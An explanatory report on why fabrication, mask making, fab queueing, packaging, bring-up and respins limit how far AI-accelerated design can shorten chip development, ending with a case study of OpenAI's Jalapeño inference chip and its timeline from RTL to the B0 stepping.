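# Fabrication, bring-up and respins as serial delays in chip development

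## From finished design to usable chip: the steps and why their times add up

Engineers write and check the design of a computer chip, or integrated circuit, on computers. A factory then builds the chip, and engineers must test it before it can become a product. Building and testing take months, and longer if the tests reveal a fault, because fixing it may mean building the chip again. Faster design tools do not directly shorten this work, so it limits how much they can speed up the whole process.

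The limit matters more as design gets faster. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI system from Verkor that took about 80 hours to turn a short written request and a published algorithm into the layout of an accelerator for language models. The layout was for a field-programmable gate array, a ready-made chip that users can reconfigure, so nothing had to be manufactured. A dedicated chip with the same function would still have needed a factory and a test laboratory. Forecasters of AI progress similarly ask whether training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, would hold back AI research even if AI did the rest of the work much faster.

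### Specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis's introduction to chip-design software, divides the life of a chip into thirteen stages. The first is planning, in which a company decides what the chip is for and sets targets for its speed, power use, area and cost. Architects turn this specification into a block diagram. Logic designers then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each tick of its clock.

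Verification, or checking the RTL, takes up to 70% of the effort on a project, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers simulate the design on millions of inputs and, for some critical parts, prove mathematically that no input can cause a given failure. When the checks meet their targets, the team freezes the RTL and then accepts only bug fixes. The next step is physical design, in which software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the die (the piece of silicon that becomes the chip) and wires them together. In a last round of checks, called signoff, engineers confirm that every signal arrives on time, the power supply is adequate and the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules.

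The team then sends the finished design, as a file describing the shapes on every layer, to the foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. This step is called tape-out because such files were once sent on reels of magnetic tape.

Apart from the human decisions, all the work up to tape-out is computation. More servers, better software or AI agents can speed it up, though some steps speed up more than others. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven hardware design, reports that once AI turns ideas into first drafts quickly, evaluating and verifying the drafts takes most of the time.

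### Masks, wafers and packages

After tape-out, software alters the shapes in the design file to cancel out the distortion that light will introduce when a machine prints them. After that the work is physical. A mask shop makes the mask set, the plates through which the factory prints the design onto wafers. Each patterned layer needs at least one plate. Wafers are thin discs of silicon, each with room for many copies of the chip.

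The factory, or fab, builds the chip from the bottom up. According to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*, each layer goes through a cycle of polishing, depositing material, coating with a light-sensitive resist, printing, etching, implanting ions and stripping the resist. Wong and colleagues count ten layers for the wiring alone in a cheap phone chip and nineteen in a high-performance AI processor. The whole process takes thousands of steps. The fab can't start a layer until it has finished the one beneath, which is the main reason a batch of wafers, called a lot, spends months there. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into dies and mounts each die in a housing with electrical connections.

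### Bring-up, validation and respins

The first chips go to a laboratory for bring-up, where engineers power, debug and program them for the first time. Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* that if a chip does not power up, its internal debugging circuits usually do not work either, so the engineers can see almost nothing of what went wrong. They therefore switch off complex features, such as power management and security, until they find a bare configuration that starts reliably. This typically takes a few days to a week, and turning the features back on can take several more.

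Post-silicon validation, the systematic testing of manufactured chips for faults that earlier checks missed, continues until mass production starts. Earlier checks miss faults because simulation is so slow. Mishra and colleagues estimate that an RTL simulator runs about a billion times slower than the finished chip, so simulating one second of the chip's operation would take about thirty years. Reconfigurable hardware that imitates the design is much faster and can start an operating system in hours, but real silicon does it in seconds. Engineers also need real silicon to measure true power use, heat and electrical noise. Silicon exposes more faults than a simulator, but each one is harder to trace because engineers can see only about a hundred signals in any one run, whereas a simulator lets them inspect virtually any signal.

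During bring-up and validation, engineers test real chips but do much of the diagnosis and repair in software. Qualification relies more on physical testing. In one test, engineers run chips above their normal operating temperature to weed out those that would fail early. This takes 72 to 168 hours on average, and up to 1,000 hours for chips that will go into cars or aircraft. After tests on complete boards with real software, the company decides whether to begin volume production.

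If validation turns up a serious fault, the team may need a respin, which is another pass through mask making and fabrication with a changed design. Each manufactured version is called a stepping, and the first is A0. A small repair, usually confined to the wiring, produces A1, and a larger one that normally needs a full new mask set produces B0. Krishna and colleagues estimate that one mask set for a leading 2-nanometre manufacturing process costs more than $30 million. Engineers can work around many faults by changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, so Krishna and colleagues slightly overstate the difficulty when they write that bugs in a chip, unlike software bugs, "cannot be fixed by pushing a patch". Engineers can also test a repair before paying for new masks by cutting and rejoining wires on a single chip with a beam of ions.

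### Serial latency and throughput

Extra effort shortens some of these steps but not others. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's book on managing software projects, gives the standard explanation, which is that adding workers does not speed up work whose parts must be done in order. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Serial latency is the time taken by a step that must end before the next begins and that extra workers cannot divide among themselves. Verification must end before tape-out, but much of the time it takes is not serial latency, because a company can run thousands of simulations side by side. A wafer's passage through the fab meets both conditions.

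Latency, the time one chip takes from start to finish, differs from throughput, the number of chips or designs a company finishes in a year. A fab that starts one lot of wafers a day also finishes one a day, even if each lot takes months. Adding a second fab doubles the output to two lots a day, but each lot still takes just as long.

The same goes for designs. Suppose that a chip takes 30 months and a company has three teams, which start ten months apart. Its throughput is one new chip every ten months, but the 30-month latency limits how soon it can apply the lessons of one chip to another. The third team starts in month 20, ten months before the first chip is ready for sale, so it cannot use everything the first team will learn.

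### Amdahl's law for a schedule

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process cannot shorten the whole below the time the other parts take. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, made this argument about computers. About 40% of the instructions they executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this work but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even if many processors then did everything else instantly, the computer would run only five to seven times faster.

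For a chip, let design take D months and everything after it L months. If new tools make design s times faster, the project takes D/s + L months in place of D + L, and the end-to-end speedup is

(D + L) / (D/s + L).

As s grows, D/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches (D + L)/L, which it can never exceed. In an invented example, D is 18 months and L is 12:

| Design speedup (s) | Design (months) | The rest (months) | Total (months) | End-to-end speedup |
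|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 2.17 |
| Infinite | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.5 |

When design is ten times faster (s = 10), it takes 1.8 months, so eliminating it would save less time than cutting two months from the rest of the schedule. The rest accounts for 40% of the original schedule and 87% of the shortened one.

The formula is easy to misapply because s applies to the whole of design, not just one part of it. Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a report by the software company Synopsys of speedups of up to 50 times in one workflow for producing checked RTL, but cautions that such figures do not measure an equal cut in the time to deliver a chip. In Wang's example, a twentyfold gain on one part of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235, which is what the formula gives if that part took a fifth of the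 time. Verkor's earlier report, *Design Conductor* (2026), argues that agents must handle the entire design, up to a layout ready for tape-out, to "avoid falling prey to Amdahl's law". This makes s apply to more of D but does not change L.

The formula also assumes that design ends before anything else starts. In real projects, steps overlap, as Wang points out, and the project's length depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose the chip in the example also needs software that takes 16 months to write, and the programmers start on the same day as the designers. At the original design speed, the software is ready long before the hardware. With design ten times faster, the hardware takes only 13.8 months, but the project still takes 16 because of the software, so the speedup is 1.88 instead of 2.17.

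Other departures from the formula increase the speedup. L includes some computation, such as diagnosing faults and redesigning circuits for a respin. If three of the 12 months are work of this kind and the new tools speed it up tenfold as well, the total falls to 11.1 months. The speedup is then 2.7, above the formula's ceiling of 2.5.

Amdahl's law also applies only to a fixed amount of work. In a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that the sequential share shrinks when the problem grows. A chip company can likewise use faster tools to attempt a better chip on the old schedule, which may well be worth the money but does not shorten the cycle.

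### Three ways round the limit

All this arithmetic assumes that L is fixed. That assumption needs testing, and it may hold for one part of L but not another. Even the 1,000-hour heat test is already shortened, because it uses heat to simulate years of ordinary use.

Browning (1998), in *Use of Dependency Structure Matrices for Product Development Cycle Time Reduction*, gives two basic options for speeding up work done in repeated rounds, which are faster rounds and fewer rounds. A third is to overlap activities that used to follow one another. For chips, this means shortening each pass through fabrication and testing, needing fewer passes, or doing other work during a pass. Suppose the 12 months in the example are two passes of six months each, and design already takes only 1.8 months. Shortening each pass to four months cuts the total from 13.8 months to 9.8. Doing three months of the later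 work while the wafers are in the fab cuts it to 10.8, and getting the chip right on the first pass cuts it to 7.8.

Chip companies already overlap much of this work. Their programmers write and test firmware on emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip, months before the first silicon arrives. Browning warns, however, that when teams run activities in parallel that depend on each other for information, they may have to redo work if that information changes. For a chip, the risk is greatest around tape-out. A company that orders masks before verification ends can save time, but it may have to throw the masks away if the remaining checks find a bug.

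The time that fewer passes could save varies widely. Browning cites research by Osborne at Intel, in which repeated work took between 13% and 70% of total development time and was the main reason that time varied. These figures cover all repeated work, including rounds of design that never reached a fab, so they do not isolate the time spent on respins.

Faster design tools can also shorten L indirectly, if engineers spend some of the time they save on checking. In the example, a team that can design a chip in 1.8 months might take 3.6 months and use the second half to look for faults. If the extra checking makes the second pass unnecessary, the chip is ready after 9.6 months, compared with 13.8 months if the team tapes out at 1.8 months and needs a second pass.

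## How a wafer lot spends months in the mask shop and the fab

The worked example above allowed six months for each pass through fabrication and testing. For a leading-edge AI chip, making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips takes about five to seven months, and bring-up adds more time. Machines work on the wafers for only part of this period. Following a single lot, usually 25 wafers, shows how much of the delay comes from the process itself and how much from how companies run their factories.

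### Making the masks

The lot cannot start until its first masks arrive. Mask making begins with data preparation, in which computers turn the corrected design into instructions for an electron-beam writer, the machine that draws the pattern on the plate. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report 27% growth in photomasks delivered* (2018) describes a round of surveys of mask makers by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group. Data preparation took 19 hours for processes of 11 to 15 nanometres (nm), and the instructions for a single layer filled up to 3.2 terabytes. (Labels such as 28nm and 7nm name generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) Extra processors can shorten this step because it is computation.

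The mask shop then writes the pattern onto the plate. Older machines draw it shape by shape with a single electron beam, so an intricate mask takes longer than a simple one. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reports that a mask takes 30 hours on a traditional machine and 10 hours on a multi-beam writer from IMS Nanofabrication, which has 262,144 beams. The beams sweep across the plate together, and the machine switches each one on or off at every point. The writing time therefore depends on the area of the plate and the dose of electrons it needs, not on the number of shapes in the pattern.

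Chipmakers have used some of this gain to print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use, needs especially precise masks. Peters and Stolberg (2023), in *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*, report that an EUV mask took Samsung 14 to 18 hours to write. Finer detail requires a less sensitive resist, which needs a longer exposure, as Chan-Uk Jeon, a former head of Samsung's mask development, explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). IMS's latest writer has 590,000 beams, and Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026), in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, put its write time for a 2nm EUV mask at less than a tenth of an older machine's. All three work for IMS, and they compare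 it with machines that already performed poorly on such masks.

After writing and developing the mask, the shop inspects it for defects, confirms which are real, repairs those and checks the repairs. In *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, the lithographer Harry Levinson calls this cycle the biggest technical bottleneck in mask making now that multi-beam machines have sped up the writing. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron adds that EUV masks need extra work before an order can begin, because the shop has to map every flaw in the blank plate so that the pattern can avoid flaws that can't be repaired later.

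A mask's turnaround time is the time it takes to produce and ship. An early eBeam survey put the average at 7.28 days for a 28nm mask and 12.82 days at 16nm and 20nm, the first processes where chipmakers had to split one layer's pattern between several masks. The average fell to 8.67 days at 14nm, perhaps because the mask shops had gained experience. Mask makers expected 9.52 days at 10nm and 7nm, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, on the 2017 round, gives nearly 12 days for those processes. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the average was still 11 days in 2019. Some later eBeam surveys asked industry experts for opinions instead of timings. In 2022, 70% of them predicted that EUV masks would still take longer in 2024 than the most advanced non-EUV masks took at the time, according to Semiconductor Digest (2022). In the latest survey, they ranked mask writing as the top investment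 priority for 2026, closely followed by inspection and repair, according to the eBeam Initiative (2025).

A turnaround time of 11 days is for one mask, and the 2017 survey counted 76 masks in an average set for a 7nm or 10nm chip. If each took ten hours to write, one machine would need 760 hours, or 32 days, for the whole set. Four machines would need eight days. Writing a set is therefore a throughput problem, which a mask shop can solve by buying machines, but the time to make any one mask is not. The fab needs the first layer's mask weeks before it needs the last, so much of the mask making can go on while the lot is already moving. (After a respin, the fab can also reuse the masks for layers that have not changed.)

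Many customers now worry more about how soon their masks will arrive than about what the masks cost, says Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*.

### One layer after another

In the fab, overhead vehicles carry the lot in a sealed box from machine to machine, on rails that can run for ten kilometres in a large factory. Each step in a layer's cycle, from depositing a film to stripping off the resist, needs its own type of machine. A scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and other machines clean the wafers and measure the result. The box then returns to the same types of machine for the next layer.

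Many of these steps are short. A recent scanner of the older, non-EUV kind exposes 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds. A lot takes longer because no wafer can leave until all 25 have been processed. Robert Leachman, who studies factories at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that even if each wafer spends a minute under the scanner, 45 minutes may pass before a robot can take the box away. Furnace steps can take hours because the furnaces have to heat and cool the wafers gently.

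The usual measure of a fab's speed is days per mask layer, which covers all the time from one exposure to the next. Before chipmakers used EUV in production, Semiconductor Engineering gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days, with the best fabs at 0.8. The table compares the cycle times the publication gave for four process generations with what they would be at 1.5 days per layer.

| Process | Mask layers | Published fab cycle time (days) | At 1.5 days per layer |
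|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 40–50 | 40 | 60–75 |
| 14nm and 10nm | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 7nm | 80–85 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5nm without EUV (forecast) | 100 | 100 | 150 |

The published times assume about one day per layer, which is fairly fast for a fab. A new process runs more slowly at first and speeds up as it matures, so companies that use it early wait longer for their chips.

Layer counts rose so steeply because of multiple patterning. The light in older scanners could not print the finest lines in one exposure, so fabs used two or three, each with its own etching and cleaning. Printing a layer twice roughly doubles the time it takes. One scheme for very fine lines needed about 60 operations for a single layer.

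EUV light can print many of these layers in one exposure, so the 5nm forecast did not come true. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* (2020) measured the bars on a graph from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and estimated that its 5nm process used about 81 masks, compared with 87 at 7nm, and would have needed 115 without EUV. SemiWiki's estimates are lower, at 70 masks for 5nm and 78 for 7nm, but they also show a decrease. At one day per layer, 5nm wafers would have taken 70 to 81 days. This range is inferred from mask counts, because fabs keep their real cycle times secret. TSMC confirms the direction of the change in its 2020 annual report, which gives shorter cycle time as one reason for using EUV in its 6nm process.

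The fall did not last. TSMC's first 3nm process had about 25 EUV layers, almost twice as many as 5nm, according to SemiAnalysis. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, said in 2025 that 120 days was typical for 2nm wafers (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Rapidus is selling speed, so it has a reason to make its rivals look slow. But SEMI, the industry's trade association, also says wafers take four months in a leading-edge fab, where they go through 1,500 steps. If the 5nm and 2nm figures are both roughly right, 3nm wafers probably take between 80 and 120 days.

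Four months for 1,500 steps is an average of nearly two hours per step, far longer than most machines need for 25 wafers.

### Waiting for machines

In *Durations of process steps*, on the SemiWiki forum, the user jms_embedded asked engineers how a lot's time in the fab is spent. One replied that a lot takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as it would in an empty fab, where it would never have to wait for a machine. Fab engineers call this ratio the X-factor, the fab cycle time divided by the raw process time, which is the time wafers spend being worked on. At that ratio, a cycle time of 120 days would include 34 to 48 days of processing and 72 to 86 days of waiting.

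These figures are informal, but other sources broadly agree. In a later thread, *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded collected X-factors of 3 to 5 from published papers. At one to two days per layer, those factors imply between 5 and 16 hours of actual processing per layer. Semiconductor Engineering also identifies waiting as the largest part of the cycle time.

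Little's law connects the waiting to the number of lots in the fab. In a steady state, when lots leave as fast as they start,

cycle time = lots in the fab / lots started per month.

KLA-Tencor, which makes inspection machines, gives the example of a fab that contains 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. If lots finish in the order they started, a new lot joins behind 12,000 others, and the fab needs three months to finish those at 4,000 a month. This relationship holds for averages even when lots overtake each other. If the fab could keep starting 4,000 lots a month with only 8,000 inside, the cycle time would be two months.

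Little's law does not explain why the other 4,000 lots are there. They are there because the machines are busy and the work is irregular. The standard approximation for the average wait at a single machine is

wait ≈ V × u/(1 − u) × t,

where t is the average time a job takes and u is the machine's utilisation, the share of the available time in which it is working. V measures irregularity, both in when jobs arrive and in how long they take. It is 0 if everything runs like clockwork and 1 if arrivals and job times are random in the way that textbook models of queues assume.

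A breakdown shows where u/(1 − u) comes from. Suppose a machine stops for ten hours. At 80% utilisation, eight hours of work build up in that time. When the machine restarts, new work still takes up 80% of its time, so it has only 20% left for the backlog, which takes 40 hours to clear. Clearing the backlog takes 90 hours at 90% utilisation and 190 hours at 95%, because each of these increases halves the spare capacity while making the backlog only slightly bigger.

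The next table gives the average wait when jobs take an hour on average and V equals 1. The last column is for ten identical machines that share one queue.

| Utilisation | u/(1 − u) | Wait at one machine | Wait with ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours | 1 hour 39 minutes |

Sharing a queue among machines makes waits much shorter, because each lot can go to whichever machine becomes free first. Lots in large fabs still wait for weeks, even though these fabs have dozens of machines of each main type, which might be expected to keep queues short even at 90% utilization.

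The engineers in the two SemiWiki discussions give several reasons. Chipmaking machines are so precise that they constantly need small interventions, and each intervention delays the lots waiting behind it. Lots at different stages compete for the same machines, since a scanner may serve an early layer of one chip and a late layer of another. A fab that makes many products also has to change machine settings between them, and may hold lots back so it can process several with the same mask. These things all raise V or take machines out of the shared pool. A memory factory that makes one product for years can tune its line much more closely, and one contributor thinks it can run its most expensive machines at nearly full capacity with little extra delay.

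### Why fabs accept the queues

An idle machine costs its owner almost as much as a busy one. Levinson's example is a $20 million mask-making tool, which adds about $500 an hour to costs if its owner writes it off over five years. At 80% utilisation, each hour of useful work costs $625. At 95% it costs $526, or 16% less, and the machine produces 19% more. A fab with thousands of lots to process therefore saves a great deal by keeping its machines busy, while a box of wafers waiting on a rack costs it little. In the single-machine model, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% makes the wait almost five times as long, but the customer bears much of the cost of that delay.

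Queues also protect the fab's output. If a machine upstream fails, the scanners can work through the lots already waiting in front of them. One engineer on the forum says the first rule of running a fab is to keep the lithography machines supplied at all times. Another disagrees that lithography should be the bottleneck and says a well-run fab balances its machines. But this engineer thinks even a balanced fab needs queues, because without them the first unexpected event would stop everything.

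How long a queue a fab should accept depends on the product. A maker of diodes may not care how long a lot takes and can load its fab heavily. A chipmaker whose new process still produces many faulty chips has good reason to run faster, because its engineers learn about the faults from each finished lot. Foundries need to react to changes in their customers' orders. They also sell some customers priority for hot lots, which delays the other lots in the fab.

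Much of the wait therefore depends on how full the fab's owner chooses to run it, which the chip's designer usually cannot control. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes scanners, says that a fab at very low utilisation can run at raw process time. The earlier point that a second fab doubles output without making any lot faster holds only if the second fab is as full as the first. If the owner spreads the same number of lots over both, the queues shrink and every lot finishes sooner. Strictly, only the raw process time counts as serial latency, because extra machines can shorten the rest.

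When orders exceed capacity, however, customers may wait for their wafers to be started, and each layer also takes longer, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the electronic components trade association ECIA. An AI boom that fills the leading fabs can therefore lengthen L, the time after tape-out, while AI tools are shortening design.

### Packaging and test

ECIA allows four to eight weeks for assembling and testing an ordinary chip. AI chips take longer because most of them need advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), puts processor dies and stacks of memory side by side on a thin connecting layer and then mounts the assembly on a base. The memory has to be ready before this can begin, so a late delivery from another company can hold up finished processors.

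Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, assumes that testing the wafers and cutting them up takes one to four weeks, and that CoWoS, final assembly and testing take about eight more, for a total of about nine to twelve weeks. It uses these assumptions, which are not timings of particular lots, to estimate when chips in volume production used up scarce parts. A company that needs only a few dozen first samples for bring-up might get them sooner.

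Testing takes up more of this period as packages become more complex. Nvidia's Blackwell processors reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper. Tom's Hardware explains that Blackwell joins two large processor dies, and engineers have to test the parts separately and again during package assembly. Transport also adds some time. TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona in October 2025 but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, according to I-Connect007's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025).

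### Physical minimum, queueing and logistics

A 2nm AI chip takes roughly 194 to 215 days to make: 11 for the first masks, 120 in the fab, and 63 to 84 for packaging and test. The mask figure comes from an older process and may be too low for EUV masks. Only the fab time can be clearly split into work and waiting.

| Stage | Total (days) | Physical minimum | Queueing | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
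| First masks | 11 | At least 1.5 for data preparation and writing | Unknown | Shipping to the fab |
| Fab | 120 | 34–48 | 72–86 | Short automated trips, included in the total |
| Packaging and test | 63–84 | Unknown | Unknown | Shipping between sites |

The mask shop's remaining nine or so days include real work, mainly inspection and repair, but mask makers do not publish how long a plate waits between steps. Packaging time is even harder to divide. CoWoS capacity was scarce in 2025, so some of packaging's eight weeks may well be queueing. The rest is bonding, curing and testing, which each package has to go through in order. Logistics, in the narrow sense of moving things from place to place, is probably the smallest of the three parts. One forum contributor recalled that lots spend two-thirds of their time in transport or its buffers, but a lot in a buffer is mostly waiting for a machine.

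If the fab removed all its queues and nothing else changed, the total time for the pass would fall to between 108 and 143 days. Packaging and test would account for more than half of that.

The fab's minimum of 34 to 48 days also applies only to a full lot. While a machine works on one wafer, the others in the box wait, and this wait counts as processing time because the lot as a whole is in the machine. One contributor to the forum suggests that machines may spend as little as 24 hours in total on any single wafer. A fab that processed wafers one at a time, as Rapidus plans to do, could therefore reduce the raw process time itself.

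## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a nine-month design and the year after tape-out

AI helped design Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, but the chip still had to go through the fab and the laboratory. OpenAI built it for inference, or running finished AI models to answer users' requests. Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies, helped design it, and TSMC manufactures it. OpenAI says the design took nine months. It planned to start using the chip about 13 months after tape-out, with most of the production coming a year later.

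### When the design began

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño on 24 June 2026 and said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. A summary at the top of the announcement gives nine months for "design to production", but OpenAI had only samples at that point.

The nine months start with the first RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers an August conference talk by OpenAI's engineers. The engineers dated the chip's architectural concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring for the team. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, a podcast interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions having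 also heard 19 months.

The 9- and 16-month counts are compatible because they start from different events. The 9-month count runs from February to November 2025, so it excludes the hiring and the early work on the architecture. The design took 11 to 13 months when counted from the architecture concept.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
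| About February 2025 | First RTL code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About late May 2026 | First chips (A0) reach the laboratory |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom present working samples |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results; B0 is in the fab |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned production |

The dates for the first RTL code and the first chips are inferences from the durations that OpenAI and SemiAnalysis gave.

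### What AI did before tape-out

According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the design team explore ways of implementing the chip, measure and verify each version sooner, and optimise the arithmetic circuits.

The team started without a complete specification, so it had a lot to explore. Engineers simulated the AI models that the chip would run, measured the size, speed and power use of the circuits, and then changed the design. An internal AI model and XLS, a language for describing hardware, sped up this process. According to ServeTheHome, major changes went in right up to the day of the RTL freeze. Late changes are normally risky because they can invalidate finished checks, so a team can make them safely only if it can verify quickly.

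*Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum, quotes Ho on how AI agents help with this. Engineers run hundreds of agents overnight on verification, shrinking circuits and timing closure (adjusting a layout until every signal arrives on time). The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the settings and try again. Some of the gain probably comes from not having to wait for an engineer. If a run takes four hours and nobody looks at the result until morning, the team gets one attempt a night. An agent that responds immediately can make three attempts in 12 hours.

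For the arithmetic circuits, the AI started with components that engineers had already optimised and used large amounts of computing power to search for better versions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Business Insider that this made the components much smaller and saved weeks, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about the interview. OpenAI's figures, reported by Shan and colleagues, show that the matrix engine, which does the multiplication that makes up most of a language model's computation, shrank by 10%, and the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once shrank by 8%.

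Space matters because Jalapeño's main die is already about as large as a scanner can print in one exposure. OpenAI could therefore add more circuits only by making them smaller. This work mainly improved the chip rather than shortening the schedule. Without AI, the team might have had to accept lower performance or spend longer on the design.

### Six months to the first samples

The November tape-out covered the whole package as well as the main die. Shan and colleagues say that by late August the team had worked with real chips for only three months, so the first ones must have arrived around late May, six months after tape-out. That is in the middle of the five to seven months estimated above for masks, wafers and packaging. There is no sign that AI shortened this part of the schedule.

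ServeTheHome, however, reports that OpenAI's timeline showed Codex, the company's coding agent, running on the chip in "early 2026". If that means by the end of March, manufacturing took at most five months, which is plausible if the fab gave the first wafers priority. The team would then have had at least five months for bring-up by late August. The total time from tape-out to deployment would be the same.

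In September 2025, Tom's Hardware cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had pushed internally to roll out the chip in the second quarter of 2026, but that the rollout had slipped to the third quarter at the earliest. OpenAI later planned it for the end of 2026. With tape-out in November and six months of manufacturing, the original target would have left about a month for bring-up, qualification and installation.

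### Writing software for the new chip

A new chip needs kernels, programs that each carry out one operation of an AI model as efficiently as possible on that hardware. New model families usually need new kernels too. Writing them is specialist work that can take up much of the time after the first samples arrive.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that AI could do this work. The chip has simple, predictable rules for where data is stored and how its cores communicate, so an agent can more easily try many arrangements and find the fastest. The agents start with correct but slow kernels. Engineers were closely involved at first, but a more powerful internal version of Codex later took over more of the work, according to Shan and colleagues. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and automated tests check whether their results are correct.

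The best evidence that this worked comes from three open-weight models that OpenAI had not originally planned to run on the chip: GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI reports that its team used Codex to bring all three to high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 needed a type of kernel that OpenAI had never written for its own use, and Codex wrote it without help from the kernel engineers. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts, although this does not mean that the whole model ran that much faster.

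At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on these models as the Nvidia systems that OpenAI chose for comparison. OpenAI supplied these results, and Shan and colleagues checked benchmark runs in its laboratory. They caution, however, that the benchmark is easier to optimise for than the long, many-step tasks that AI agents perform.

OpenAI's programmers also have a simulator, chilisim, that predicts how fast a program will run on the chip. Shan and colleagues report that its predictions are within 5% of measurements on real hardware. That is accurate enough to identify a program that is 50% faster than another, but not to choose between two that differ by 2%. Simulators of this kind are usually much faster than RTL simulators because they don't have to reproduce every signal.

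In principle, programmers can use a good simulator to tune their kernels while the first wafers are still in the fab. It is unclear how much chilisim made this possible. OpenAI could measure the simulator's 5% error only after it had real chips, and it may have used those measurements to improve the simulator, so the early predictions could have been less accurate.

Faster kernel writing brings the launch forward only if software is on the critical path, and by late August it probably was not. Shan and colleagues considered the software proven and expected most of the remaining hurdles to be in hardware, including how many chips suppliers could make and how well OpenAI could run them in data centres. OpenAI said it was still improving the software but also had to finish qualifying the chip for production. It planned to collect reliability data with its data-centre partners through January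 2027, and AI can do little to speed up a test of whether machines keep working for months.

### Why there is a B0 stepping

In late August, when OpenAI was publishing results from A0, a B0 stepping was already in the fab. OpenAI has not reported a fault in A0 serious enough to require a new stepping. The A0 samples from June ran AI models at the clock speed and power planned for production.

The known changes suggest that OpenAI made B0 to improve the chip. B0 should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than A0, according to Shan and colleagues. It also has much better tracing, which records what happens inside the chip as a program runs. A0's tracing was limited, and Shan and colleagues think experience with A0 probably guided the improvement. Better tracing should help engineers and AI agents see why a kernel is slow. OpenAI has not published a full list of the changes, so B0 may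 also contain repairs.

A 25% gain matters a lot to OpenAI, which is short of electricity for its data centres. Broadcom is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño systems in 2027, according to VectorShift's transcript of Broadcom's June earnings call. If B0 does 25% more work at the same power, using it in all of those systems would be like adding more than 300 megawatts of A0 systems without using more electricity.

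The respin may also have caused OpenAI little delay, because its programmers could keep working with A0 while the fab made B0. Wafers in the fab on 25 August would come out by late December if fabrication took no more than 120 days. Packaging and test would take another nine to twelve weeks, so finished B0 chips would arrive between late October 2026 and mid-March 2027. The first systems OpenAI deploys could therefore contain either version, but B0 would be ready for most of the 2027 production. Some qualification tests would probably have to be repeated on B0.

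A first-silicon success is a chip that goes into production without a respin. If Jalapeño goes into volume production as B0, it will not count as one, even though A0 worked well. Counts of respins can therefore overstate how often chips fail.

### Reaching volume production

OpenAI expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026 and more capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. They put a 128-chip system's power use at about 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would power roughly a million chips.

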